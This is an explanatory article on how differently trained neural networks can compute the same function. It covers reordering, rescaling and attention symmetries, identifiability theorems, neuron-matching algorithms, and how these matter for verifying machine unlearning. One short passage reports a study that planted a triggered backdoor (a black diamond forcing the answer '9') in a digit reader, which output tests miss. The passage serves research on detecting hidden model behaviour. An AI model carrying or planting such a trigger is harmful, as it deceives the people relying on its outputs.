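# Comparing trained neural networks across runs when different weights can compute the same function

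## How can two networks with different weights compute the same function?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It is built from neurons, also called units, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a constant called a weight, adds the products and one further constant called the bias (counted here among the weights), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The first layer takes the input itself, such as the pixels of an image, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. The layers before the last are called hidden layers. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

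Training starts from random weights. For each batch of training examples, it measures the error of the outputs (the loss) and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One complete training is called a run. Two runs of the same recipe on the same data end with different weights because several parts of training are random. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the starting weights, the order of the examples, random alterations to the examples, and random operations inside the network such as dropout, which switches neurons off during training. A programmer can fix all of these with a seed, the number that starts off a computer's random number generator, but a seed doesn't control the hardware. When many processors add up numbers together, the order of addition varies, and so does the rounding. In *The FID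 Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image generator 24 times with identical seeds. The final weights still differed by about 5 to 6% of their total length (33% in one run), although the measured quality of the images hardly changed.

Runs with different seeds tend to perform about equally well. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of language models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of only 0.0082 across five runs when both the starting weights and the data order varied. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did, so either source of randomness alone produces nearly the whole spread.

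Two networks can be equally accurate without giving the same answers, but sometimes their answers nearly match too. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to sort elliptic curves, objects from number theory, into two classes. On average, two of these networks gave the same answer on 99.2% of the test curves. Konda also tested blends of each pair's weights, taken along the straight line between them. The trained networks each scored about 99%, but accuracy at the worst blend averaged 44% over the 1,225 pairs, which is worse than guessing. It is hard to say how much of this drop reflects a real difference between the networks, because Konda did not match up their neurons first, and the order in which a network stores its neurons has no effect on its output.

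### Symmetries and orbits

Write θ for the complete list of a network's weights and f(θ, x) for its output on the input x. A symmetry is a change g of the weights for which

f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x)

holds at every weight setting θ and every input x. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, treat this as the strictest of several definitions. Looser ones ask only that the loss stay the same, or that the outputs agree on some particular batch of data. The symmetries of a given kind form a group, which means that one symmetry followed by another is again a symmetry, and that each has an inverse that undoes it. The orbit of θ is the set of all weight settings that the group can reach from θ. Every network in an orbit computes the same function.

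ReLU networks have two obvious kinds of symmetry, reordering and rescaling. You can reorder the neurons within a layer, as long as each keeps its own bias and its incoming and outgoing weights, because the next layer sums their contributions and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. You can also rescale a neuron. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c, multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Every ReLU network has both symmetries, as Rolnick and Kording note in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019). Some ReLU networks have further symmetries, and other architectures have their own.

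### An example with two neurons

Take a network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons without biases, and one output:

A(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(−2x)

The weights going into the neurons are 1 and −2, and the weights coming out are 3 and 1, which makes the weight vector (1, −2, 3, 1). Now swap the two neurons. The formula becomes 1·ReLU(−2x) + 3·ReLU(x), with weight vector (−2, 1, 1, 3). Next, double the weight going into the ReLU(−2x) neuron and halve the weight coming out of it, then halve the weight going into the ReLU(x) neuron and double the one coming out. The result is

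B(x) = 0.5·ReLU(−4x) + 6·ReLU(0.5x)

with weight vector (−4, 0.5, 0.5, 6). For positive x, only the ReLU(x) term of A is active and gives 3x, while B gives 6 · 0.5x = 3x. For negative x, A gives −2x and B gives 0.5 · (−4x) = −2x. At zero both give zero. The two functions are identical everywhere.

The weight vectors look unrelated. Their entries differ by 5, −2.5, 2.5 and −5, so the distance between them is √62.5, or about 7.9, which is more than the length of either vector. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.09, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

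Two networks with similar weights can also compute different functions. Flipping the sign of A's last weight gives C(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 1·ReLU(−2x). C's weights are much closer to A's than B's are, but C gives the wrong answer for every negative input.

| Network | Weight vector | Distance from A | Cosine with A | Hidden activations at x = 2 | Hidden activations at x = −1 | Outputs at x = 2 and x = −1 |
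|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −2, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 6 and 2 |
| B | (−4, 0.5, 0.5, 6) | 7.9 | 0.09 | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | 6 and 2 |
| C | (1, −2, 3, −1) | 2 | 0.87 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 6 and −2 |

The factor c can be any positive number, so the orbit of A contains infinitely many networks besides B, some of them arbitrarily far from A. Reordering gives only finitely many copies, but the number grows extremely fast with the size of the layer. A layer of n neurons has n! = n · (n−1) · … · 1 possible orders, which is 2 for the example and 3,628,800 for a layer of ten. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the count for a network with three layers of 512 neurons at 10^3498, compared with an upper estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. The seed alone determines which of these copies a run reaches.

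In *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024) tested how the order of hidden neurons affects the distance between networks trained on handwritten digits. They took one set of random starting weights for a network with 512 hidden neurons and made copies in which they swapped neurons between 0 and 511 times. Then they trained the original and the copies with different batch orders. After training, the distance between a copy and the original closely tracked the number of swaps, as did the rise in loss along the line between them. The shuffled order survived training almost intact. In such a network, then, much of the raw distance between two runs reflects which neuron ended up in which position. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues call plain Euclidean distance between weights "not meaningful", though they think it becomes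 usable once a matching procedure has lined up the neurons.

### Weights, activations and outputs

Someone who wants to know whether two networks are "the same" can look at their weights, at the activations in their hidden layers, or at their outputs. There are also three different claims that such a person might be trying to establish:

- The networks have the same weights up to symmetry, meaning that they lie in one orbit.
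- They compute the same function, meaning that their outputs agree on every possible input.
- They behave the same on a data sample, meaning that their outputs agree on the inputs somebody tried.

Each claim implies the one below it but not the one above it. A and C agree on every positive input, so a test set of only positive numbers would not distinguish them.

Trained networks can also agree on one set of inputs and differ on another. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a properly nested order or had neither property, so the strings fitted two rules equally well, one checking only the numbers and the other checking the nesting. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings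 of this kind. When tested on strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, one group of networks accepted nearly all of them, another mostly rejected them, and a small third group judged them by the first symbol alone. The networks differed in depth and some training settings as well as in their seeds, but the seed was one of the factors that influenced which rule a network followed. Konda's figure of 99.2% is similarly limited because it comes from a test set, and two networks could agree there but disagree on curves unlike those in it.

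The difference can also be deliberate. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor, a hidden response set off by a particular trigger, into a network that reads house numbers. They trained it to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the picture. Comparing outputs on pictures without the diamond does not reveal the backdoor.

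Less often, two networks compute the same function even though their weights are not related by a symmetry. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single neuron, ReLU(ax + b). When a = 0, its output is always zero whether b is 0 or −1, but no reordering or rescaling turns one setting into the other. For some architectures, mathematicians have proved that the function determines the weights up to known symmetries under stated conditions, but ReLU networks are a harder case.

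Hidden activations alone cannot show whether two networks compute the same function. A and C have identical hidden activations on every input but compute different functions because their output weights differ. A and B compute the same function with different activations because their neurons are ordered and scaled differently. Spare neurons can produce larger discrepancies. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study a table that records, for each pair of inputs, how similar a hidden layer's activations are. The table is a popular basis for comparing networks because reordering the neurons does not change it. Yet they constructed networks that compute exactly the same function and have nearly uncorrelated tables. They added a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, duplicated it, and rescaled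 the copies, which changed the table greatly without affecting the output. Ordinary training need not produce networks close to these, and they also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute the function makes the table unique again. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), recommends comparing both activations and outputs, since each gives only a partial view.

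### Checking that a model has forgotten

Machine unlearning is one area where people would like to make such comparisons. It attempts to remove the influence of particular training examples, called the forget set, from a trained model. The rest of the training data form the retain set. A company might want to do this because someone has asked it to erase their data, as Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows. The straightforward way is to discard the model and train a new one, the retrained model, on the retain set alone, but this is expensive for a large network. Most methods therefore adjust the existing weights, for instance by training a little longer on the retain set or by increasing the loss on the forget set. It is not obvious from the resulting model whether the adjustment has worked.

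The retrained model is a natural reference because it was never trained on the forget set. Both *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) and *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) call it the "gold standard". According to Cosma and Finke, most existing checks are based on outputs. Accuracy on the retain set should not drop, accuracy on the forget set should match the retrained model's, and membership inference, a test that guesses whether a given example was in the training data, should do no better than chance. These checks only measure behaviour on a sample. Someone who suspects that traces of the deleted data remain inside the network would also want to compare weights or activations. The retrained model is an awkward reference for that comparison because it comes from a different run.

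Cosma and Finke give the original model and the retrained one the same seed, so that differences between them reflect the unlearning and not the random starting weights. This is sensible when one team controls both runs, but an outside inspector may have no say over the seeds. Sharing a seed also doesn't remove chance altogether, as the 24 identically seeded runs of Dufour and colleagues show. Two retrained models that differ only in their randomness will lie some distance apart, and that distance is the noise floor. The distance from an unlearned model to a retrained one means little until it is compared with the noise floor.

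Symmetries can inflate both numbers. If they account for most of the distance between runs, removing them might make the comparison sensitive enough to detect leftover influence from the forget set, but it might not if runs still differ a good deal after their neurons are matched. An inspector would first need to know whether separate runs can be compared meaningfully once the symmetries are removed, and then whether a close match with a retrained model would show that the deleted data have left no trace.

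## Which changes of weights leave a network's function unchanged?

Networks A and B in the two-neuron example differ by a reordering and a rescaling. Reordering neurons leaves the function unchanged in almost any network, but rescaling depends on a property of ReLU. Networks with other components have other symmetries, so you need to know the symmetry group of the architecture to remove symmetries before comparing two runs.

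### Layers of neurons

Most known symmetries follow one pattern. You change the weights going into some part of the network, then make a second change to the weights coming out that cancels the first. Write two consecutive layers as W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and σ is the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately. (The biases of the first layer change along with W₁.) Multiply W₁ by an invertible matrix M, and suppose that M can pass through σ, meaning that σ(Mz) = Nσ(z) for every z and some invertible matrix N. Then replacing W₂ by W₂N⁻¹ cancels the change:

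W₂N⁻¹σ(MW₁x) = W₂N⁻¹Nσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which matrices M qualify for seven choices of σ. Permutation matrices, which reorder the neurons, always qualify. For ReLU, M can also multiply each neuron by its own positive number, which gives the rescaling symmetry. With no nonlinear function, any invertible n × n matrix qualifies. These matrices form the general linear group, GL(n).

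The function tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Rescaling does not work, because tanh(2z) is not 2·tanh(z). Sign flips and reorderings of the neurons together give a layer of n tanh neurons 2ⁿ·n! symmetries, whereas a ReLU layer has infinitely many.

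This pattern misses some symmetries. Godfrey and colleagues list only permutations for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. But sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), so a·sigmoid(z) = a − a·sigmoid(−z). You can therefore flip the signs of a sigmoid neuron's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights if you also add each original outgoing weight a to the bias it feeds into in the next layer. Theiss and colleagues include functions of this type in their catalogue of symmetries for networks with one hidden layer.

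Rotating a ReLU layer changes the network's function. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They transformed one layer's weights, froze everything up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The later layers could recover most of the accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling, but the loss was significantly larger after a random rotation, because no change to the next layer can undo a rotation on every input.

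Image networks often use convolutional layers, which slide small filters of weights across the picture. Each filter produces a map of activations, called a channel. All positions in a channel share the same filter, so you can reorder whole channels, and with ReLU you can rescale them, but you can't treat two positions within a channel differently. Many networks also have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. This adds the fifth number of the input to the fifth number of the output, so the layers at both ends must use the same order and scale. The network therefore has fewer symmetries than the same layers would have without residual connections.

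Zhao and colleagues describe two other common components where some changes to the incoming weights leave the function unchanged, even if the outgoing weights stay the same. Batch normalisation subtracts a neuron's average over a batch of examples and divides by its spread, so multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number has no effect. The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(score) by the sum of all of them. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so you can add the same vector to every row of the weight matrix that produces the scores without changing the probabilities.

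### Attention

Transformers process a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a row vector x. Their attention layers move information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads, and each head has four weight matrices, here Q, K, V and O, for query, key, value and output. The head scores how relevant token n is to token m by computing

score(m, n) = (x_m Q)(x_n K)ᵀ = x_m QKᵀ x_nᵀ

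It then applies softmax to the scores, averages the vectors x_n V weighted by the resulting probabilities, and multiplies the average by Oᵀ. The layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs.

The scores depend on Q and K only through the product QKᵀ. You can therefore replace Q by QU and Kᵀ by U⁻¹Kᵀ for any invertible matrix U, because QU·U⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ. The same argument applies to V and O, which enter only through VOᵀ, with a separate invertible matrix T. And since the layer adds up its heads, their order does not matter. For h heads whose queries have d_h numbers each, this gives the group

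S_h × (GL(d_h) × GL(d_h))^h

where S_h stands for the reorderings of the heads. This is a lot of freedom. A layer with 12 heads and d_h = 64 has 2 · 12 · 64² = 98,304 numbers that you can vary continuously without changing its output.

These formulas don't encode the order of the tokens, so transformers need a way to mark positions. The original transformer adds a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each token before the attention layer. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this leaves the group unchanged, since it only shifts the layer's input. Many current language models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which encodes position within the attention score calculation.

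RoPE splits the d_h numbers of a query or key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates the pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. Only the difference between the two positions survives in the score, which becomes

score(m, n) = x_m Q R Kᵀ x_nᵀ

where R is the rotation for the distance m − n. If you now replace Q by QU and Kᵀ by U⁻¹Kᵀ, the middle of the formula becomes URU⁻¹. The matrix U no longer meets its inverse, so the two cancel only if URU⁻¹ = R, or equivalently UR = RU, at every distance.

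Take a head with a single pair, query (q₁, q₂) and key (k₁, k₂). Double q₁ and halve k₁. Without RoPE the score q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ stays the same. With a rotation of 90 degrees in between, the original score is q₂k₁ − q₁k₂, and the new one is ½q₂k₁ − 2q₁k₂. The stretch has changed the function. If you rotate both vectors by some further angle, however, the order of the two rotations makes no difference, and neither does multiplying the whole query by a number and dividing the whole key by it. These are the only changes that survive within a pair. Mixing different pairs fails because they rotate at different speeds. U must therefore consist of 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal, each of the form

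a −b
b  a

with a and b not both zero, which is a rotation combined with a scaling. There are d_h/2 blocks with two free numbers each, so a head with d_h = 64 has 64 free numbers in its query-key part instead of 4,096. The value-output part keeps all of its freedom because RoPE does not touch it. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) reaches the same reduction independently.

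Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, shrinks the symmetry group further. Heads that share these matrices must use the same U and the same T. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, for attention without RoPE, one pair of invertible matrices per group of heads accounts for all the remaining continuous freedom, provided the weight matrices have full rank and the heads attend differently. If the model also uses RoPE, a layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups and d_h = 128 has 8 · 128 = 1,024 free numbers in its query-key part, compared with 32 · 128² = 524,288 for a layer of the same size with neither RoPE nor shared matrices.

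Between attention layers, a transformer has ordinary layers of neurons. Models in the style of Llama, Meta's family of language models, use a variant called SwiGLU. It computes two numbers per neuron, a "gate" and an "up" value, and multiplies SiLU(gate) by up, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that multiplying the up weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. Applying the ReLU rule to the gate weights would change the function because SiLU(cz) is not c·SiLU(z), as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out.

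### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

A transformer carries each token's vector from layer to layer in the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. You can change the stream's coordinates, for instance by reordering them, without changing the network's function if you make matching adjustments to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The normalisation steps determine which coordinate changes are possible, as Sweeney (2026) shows in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*.

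LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared coordinate. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned number called a gain, and LayerNorm also adds a learned bias.

Reordering the coordinates changes neither their average nor their root mean square, so it is a symmetry for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm, provided that the gains and biases are reordered too. Flipping the sign of one coordinate is not a symmetry for LayerNorm, because LayerNorm subtracts the average. For example, the subtraction turns (3, 1, 2) into (1, −1, 0), so flipping the first coordinate beforehand would have to give (−1, −1, 0). Instead it gives (−3, 1, 2), which the subtraction leaves unchanged because its average is zero. Flipping all three coordinates works,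 since (−3, −1, −2) becomes (−1, 1, 0). LayerNorm therefore allows only a global sign flip, and the symmetry group for a stream with d coordinates has 2·d! elements. RMSNorm squares each coordinate before averaging, so its divisor does not depend on the signs. You can therefore flip each coordinate independently, which gives a group of 2^d·d! elements.

Rotations preserve a vector's length and therefore its root mean square, but RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a gain, and unequal gains rule out most rotations. Suppose two coordinates have gains 2 and 1. Stretching the first coordinate and then rotating by 45 degrees gives a different result from rotating first and then stretching along the axes, whatever gains you choose for the second version. If the gains differ, only reorderings and sign flips work, because they map axes onto axes. Two coordinates could rotate into each other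 if their gains were equal in every normalisation step of the network. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public models and found none, although single steps had up to 345 coordinates with tied gains.

You can get around this by removing the gains. A gain multiplies a coordinate just before the next matrices are applied, so you can multiply the corresponding columns of those matrices by the gain and set the gain to 1 without changing the function. With all gains equal to 1, nothing distinguishes the axes, and every rotation or reflection of the stream becomes a symmetry. The compression methods SliceGPT and QuaRot use this. The symmetry group of an RMSNorm network thus depends on whether you treat the gains as fixed parts of the architecture or as weights that you may fold into the next matrices.

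| Component | Known symmetries | Size of the group |
|---|---|---|
| n ReLU neurons | Reordering, positive rescaling | n! orders and n free factors |
| n tanh neurons | Reordering, sign flips | 2ⁿ·n! |
| Attention with h heads | Reordering heads, one invertible matrix each for query-key and value-output | h! orders and 2h·d_h² free numbers |
| The same with RoPE | As above, but the query-key matrix consists of 2 × 2 scaled rotations | h! orders and h·(d_h + d_h²) free numbers |
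| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Reordering, one global sign flip | 2·d! |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Reordering, a sign flip for each coordinate | 2^d·d! |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains absorbed | All rotations and reflections | d(d−1)/2 free angles |

### Are there any other symmetries?

Identifiability theorems show that two networks computing the same function must be related by one of these changes. Nearly all of these theorems exclude some special weight settings, and *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of why. The function f(x) = abx has two weights, a and b, and it stays the same if you multiply a by any nonzero c and divide b by c. When ab is not zero, this change relates every two settings that give the same function. But (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the zero function, and no c turns one into the other.

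In 1992, Sussmann proved that two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function exactly when reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other, as *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) summarises the theorem. A network is irreducible if no smaller network of the same kind computes the same function. The condition is necessary because spare neurons, like the one with zero outgoing weight that Theiss and colleagues added to their networks, allow other weight changes that preserve the function. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, for example, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so 1·tanh(x) + 2·tanh(x) and 1.5·tanh(x) + 1.5·tanh(x) are the same function, even though reordering and sign flips can't turn one set of weights into the other.

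Tran and colleagues proved a similar theorem for ordinary attention in 2025 and extended it to RoPE in the 2026 attention paper. In the ordinary case, the group S_h × (GL(d_h) × GL(d_h))^h is complete if all the matrices Q, K, V and O have full rank and no two heads share the same product QKᵀ. Without these conditions, other changes can also leave the function unchanged. If a column of Q is zero, the matching column of K can be anything. If two heads compute the same scores, the function depends only on the sum of their VOᵀ products, which can be split between them in many ways. With RoPE, the theorem holds for the smaller group under corresponding conditions.

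Randomly drawn weights satisfy the conditions with probability one. But training doesn't draw weights at random, and a network with more neurons than it needs may end up at or near weights that violate them. The theorem covers a single attention layer, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep network. Sweeney's result about normalisation classifies changes of coordinates that keep the gains explicit, and Sweeney doesn't claim that it covers every pair of networks that compute the same function.

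ReLU networks have exceptions that spare neurons do not explain. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair, with two inputs and three hidden neurons each:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

Each neuron of g has the incoming weights of a neuron of f with the signs reversed. The two functions are identical because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so subtracting g from f leaves (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) − 6 + 10, which is zero. No reordering or positive rescaling turns f into g, and a sign reversal is not normally a symmetry for ReLU. Sign reversal can also work for GELU and SiLU, two smooth functions common in transformers, because they satisfy the same identity. Ramakrishnan proves that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, this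 identity is the only source of extra symmetries apart from spare neurons. The contributions of the flipped neurons must add up to a constant (or to something that other neurons can absorb), so a slight change to the weights usually destroys the symmetry.

The example also matters for the theory of deeper networks, because it satisfies the geometric conditions under which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, had concluded that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, have since proved by another route that every architecture with at least two neurons in the input and each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings where the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. They also found regions where it does not, even though no neuron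 can be removed without changing the function. So in deep ReLU networks the exceptions aren't confined to a negligible set of weights.

Grigsby and colleagues describe several ways in which a network's weights can change without changing its function. A neuron in a later layer receives only positive numbers or zeros from the ReLU neurons before it, so if its weights and bias are all negative, it always outputs zero, and small changes to those weights have no effect. Similarly, if two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active on the same input, small changes to the weight between them have no effect.

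They also estimated how often extra freedom occurs by counting the independent ways small changes of the weights can alter the function. The largest possible count is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, since each hidden neuron has one free scaling factor. Among 5,000 random networks of each size with four layers of weights, 25% reached the maximum when the input and each hidden layer had 5 neurons, 48% with 10 neurons and 66% with 15. With six layers, the shares fell to 1%, 3% and 5%. These networks were tiny and untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about a trained image classifier, but they suggest that extra freedom is common in deep, narrow networks. The count also measures only continuous freedom, so it would miss a jump like the one from f to g.

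### Changes that preserve the output only on some data

All of the symmetries so far hold on every possible input. If you only require the outputs to agree on a particular dataset, many more changes of weights are allowed. Suppose that the top left pixel is black, with value zero, in every picture of a dataset of handwritten digits. The weights attached to that pixel could then take any value without changing the network's output on these pictures, but changing them could affect its output on a picture where that pixel is bright.

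The fewer inputs on which the outputs must stay the same, the more ways there are to change the weights. Zhao and colleagues consider the extreme case of a single input. If the hidden activations can never all be zero, you can apply any invertible matrix to the first layer's weights and then change the second layer to restore the output on that input. They also describe changes that preserve an average over the data but not the individual outputs. Either kind of agreement can be misleading, as it was with the backdoored house-number reader.

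Agreement on limited data can still sometimes show that two networks have the same weights up to reordering and rescaling. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Bona-Pellissier and others that gives conditions under which this holds for ReLU networks whose outputs agree on part of the input space. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) examines when even a finite set of inputs determines the weights in this sense. Weights that don't affect the output are again an obstacle. For example, if all the weights going into a hidden neuron are zero, the outputs can't fully determine that neuron's parameters. An ordinary test set isn't guaranteed to meet such conditions.

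Exact symmetries leave a network's function unchanged but can change its gradients (the directions in which training would move the weights). As *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out, if you multiply a head's query weights by c and divide its key weights by c, the query gradients are divided by c and the key gradients are multiplied by c. An unlearning method that trains a little further could therefore make two networks with the same function but different scalings compute different functions.

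### Using the wrong group

A comparison method that allows for too few symmetries will report differences between networks that compute the same function. Sweeney measured how serious this can be with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an RMSNorm language model. He made a copy with reordered and sign-flipped coordinates, then transferred to it a small set of weight changes that had taught the original to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The original scored 0.945. The copy scored 0.944 when the transfer accounted for both the order and the signs, but 0.523 when it accounted only for the order, no better than a model without the extra training.

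Wrong signs also distort weight distances. If half of the coordinates of a weight matrix W have the wrong sign in a copy, the expected squared distance between W and the copy is 2‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the length of W as a vector. Two perpendicular vectors of this length are equally far apart. So even if a method orders all the coordinates correctly, ignoring the signs can make two equivalent networks look as far apart as two unrelated ones. In an unlearning test, this would raise the noise floor.

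Allowing for too many symmetries causes the opposite error. Suppose we apply the tanh rule to the ReLU network A, 3·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(−2x), and flip the signs of its second neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The result is 3·ReLU(x) − 1·ReLU(2x), which gives 2 and 0 at x = 2 and x = −1, where A gives 6 and 2. A method that ignored such flips would treat these two networks as the same. When Sweeney flipped coordinates independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, its next-token scores changed by as much as 105.8. Permitted changes altered the scores of seven other models by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. For unlearning, allowing too many symmetries is more dangerous than allowing too few, because the method might erase the difference an inspector is looking for and pass a model that still differs from the retrained one.

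Sweeney's test is to apply a proposed symmetry to a network and check whether its outputs change. If they change by more than rounding error, the proposed symmetry group is too large. There is no equally simple test for whether a group is too small, because the missing symmetry could be one that nobody has thought of.

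## How are the neurons of two trained networks matched?

Alignment takes two weight vectors A and B and searches a symmetry group G for the symmetry g that brings B closest to A:

d(A, B) = min ‖A − g·B‖ over all g in G

In the two-neuron example, A = (1, −2, 3, 1) and B = (−4, 0.5, 0.5, 6) are 7.9 apart. Swapping B's neurons gives (0.5, −4, 6, 0.5), which is 3.7 from A. Rescaling the swapped neurons reduces the distance to zero.

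Most alignment methods for ordinary layers search only over reorderings. Ainsworth and colleagues, whose three methods are the usual starting point, mention rescaling but leave it out, since they consider its importance unclear. Reordering doesn't change the length of a weight vector, so

‖A − g·B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2·A·(g·B)

and only the last term depends on g. The closest reordering is therefore the one whose dot product with A is largest.

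### Matching a single layer

Suppose that two networks have three neurons each in some layer, and that we have a similarity score for every possible pair:

| | B's neuron 1 | B's neuron 2 | B's neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's neuron 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A's neuron 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A's neuron 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A matching picks one entry from each row and each column, and the best matching has the largest total. A greedy approach takes the largest available entry at each step. It pairs 1 with 1 (0.9), then 3 with 3 (0.7), which leaves 2 with 2 (0.1), for a total of 1.7. The best matching pairs A's neuron 1 with B's neuron 2, A's neuron 2 with B's neuron 1, and 3 with 3, for a total of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3. Compared with the greedy matching, A's neuron 1 contributes 0.1 less and its neuron 2 contributes 0.7 more.

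With three neurons you can try all six matchings, but with 512 there are too many to try. Finding the best one is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in a number of steps that grows only as n³. The algorithm assigns a number to every row and column such that each entry is at most its row number plus its column number. A matching uses each row and column once, so its total can't exceed the sum of all these numbers. In the example, the rows can be assigned 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 and the columns 0.1, 0 and 0. These add up to 2.3, so no matching can total more than 2.3. The algorithm adjusts the numbers until some matching's total equals their sum, which proves that no other matching is better.

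### Weight matching

Deep networks are harder to match because neighbouring hidden layers share a weight matrix. Reordering a hidden layer reorders the rows of the weight matrix before it and the columns of the one after it. If P₁ and P₂ are the permutation matrices for two neighbouring hidden layers, the matrix W between them becomes P₂WP₁ᵀ, so the best order for each layer depends on the order of the other.

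A network with one hidden layer doesn't have this problem, so the Hungarian algorithm can find its closest reordering exactly. For two or more hidden layers, Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the closest reordering is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found one. They show that any quadratic assignment problem can be rewritten as a matching problem. An example of quadratic assignment, which is notoriously difficult, is placing factories so that the heaviest traffic travels the shortest distances.

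Their weight matching method settles for an approximation:

1. Start with all layers of B in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of every other layer fixed. For each neuron of A and each neuron of B in that layer, add the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights. This gives a similarity table like the one above.
3. Solve the assignment problem for the table and reorder the layer accordingly.
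4. Do the same for the other hidden layers, in random order, and keep making passes through the network until nothing changes.

No step can lower the total similarity, and there are only finitely many possible matchings, so the procedure must stop. But it may stop at a matching that you could improve only by changing two layers at once. The result can also depend on the random order in which the procedure visits the layers.

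The method needs both sets of weights but no data. On a single graphics processor, it took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

The repeated passes and the use of outgoing weights both matter. Ainsworth and colleagues give an example of two small networks, A and B, that both exactly or very nearly compute f(x) = x. Each begins with two neurons whose incoming weights are 1 and slightly more than 1. The later layers of A use only the first neuron, and those of B use only the second. If a method goes through the layers once and compares only incoming weights, it pairs the first neuron of A with the first of B, and the second with the second. Averaging the two networks' weights then gives a network that computes about 0.5x. Weight matching makes the same pairing on its first visit to that layer. After reordering the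 next layer, it returns and swaps the pair, so the averaged network computes almost exactly x.

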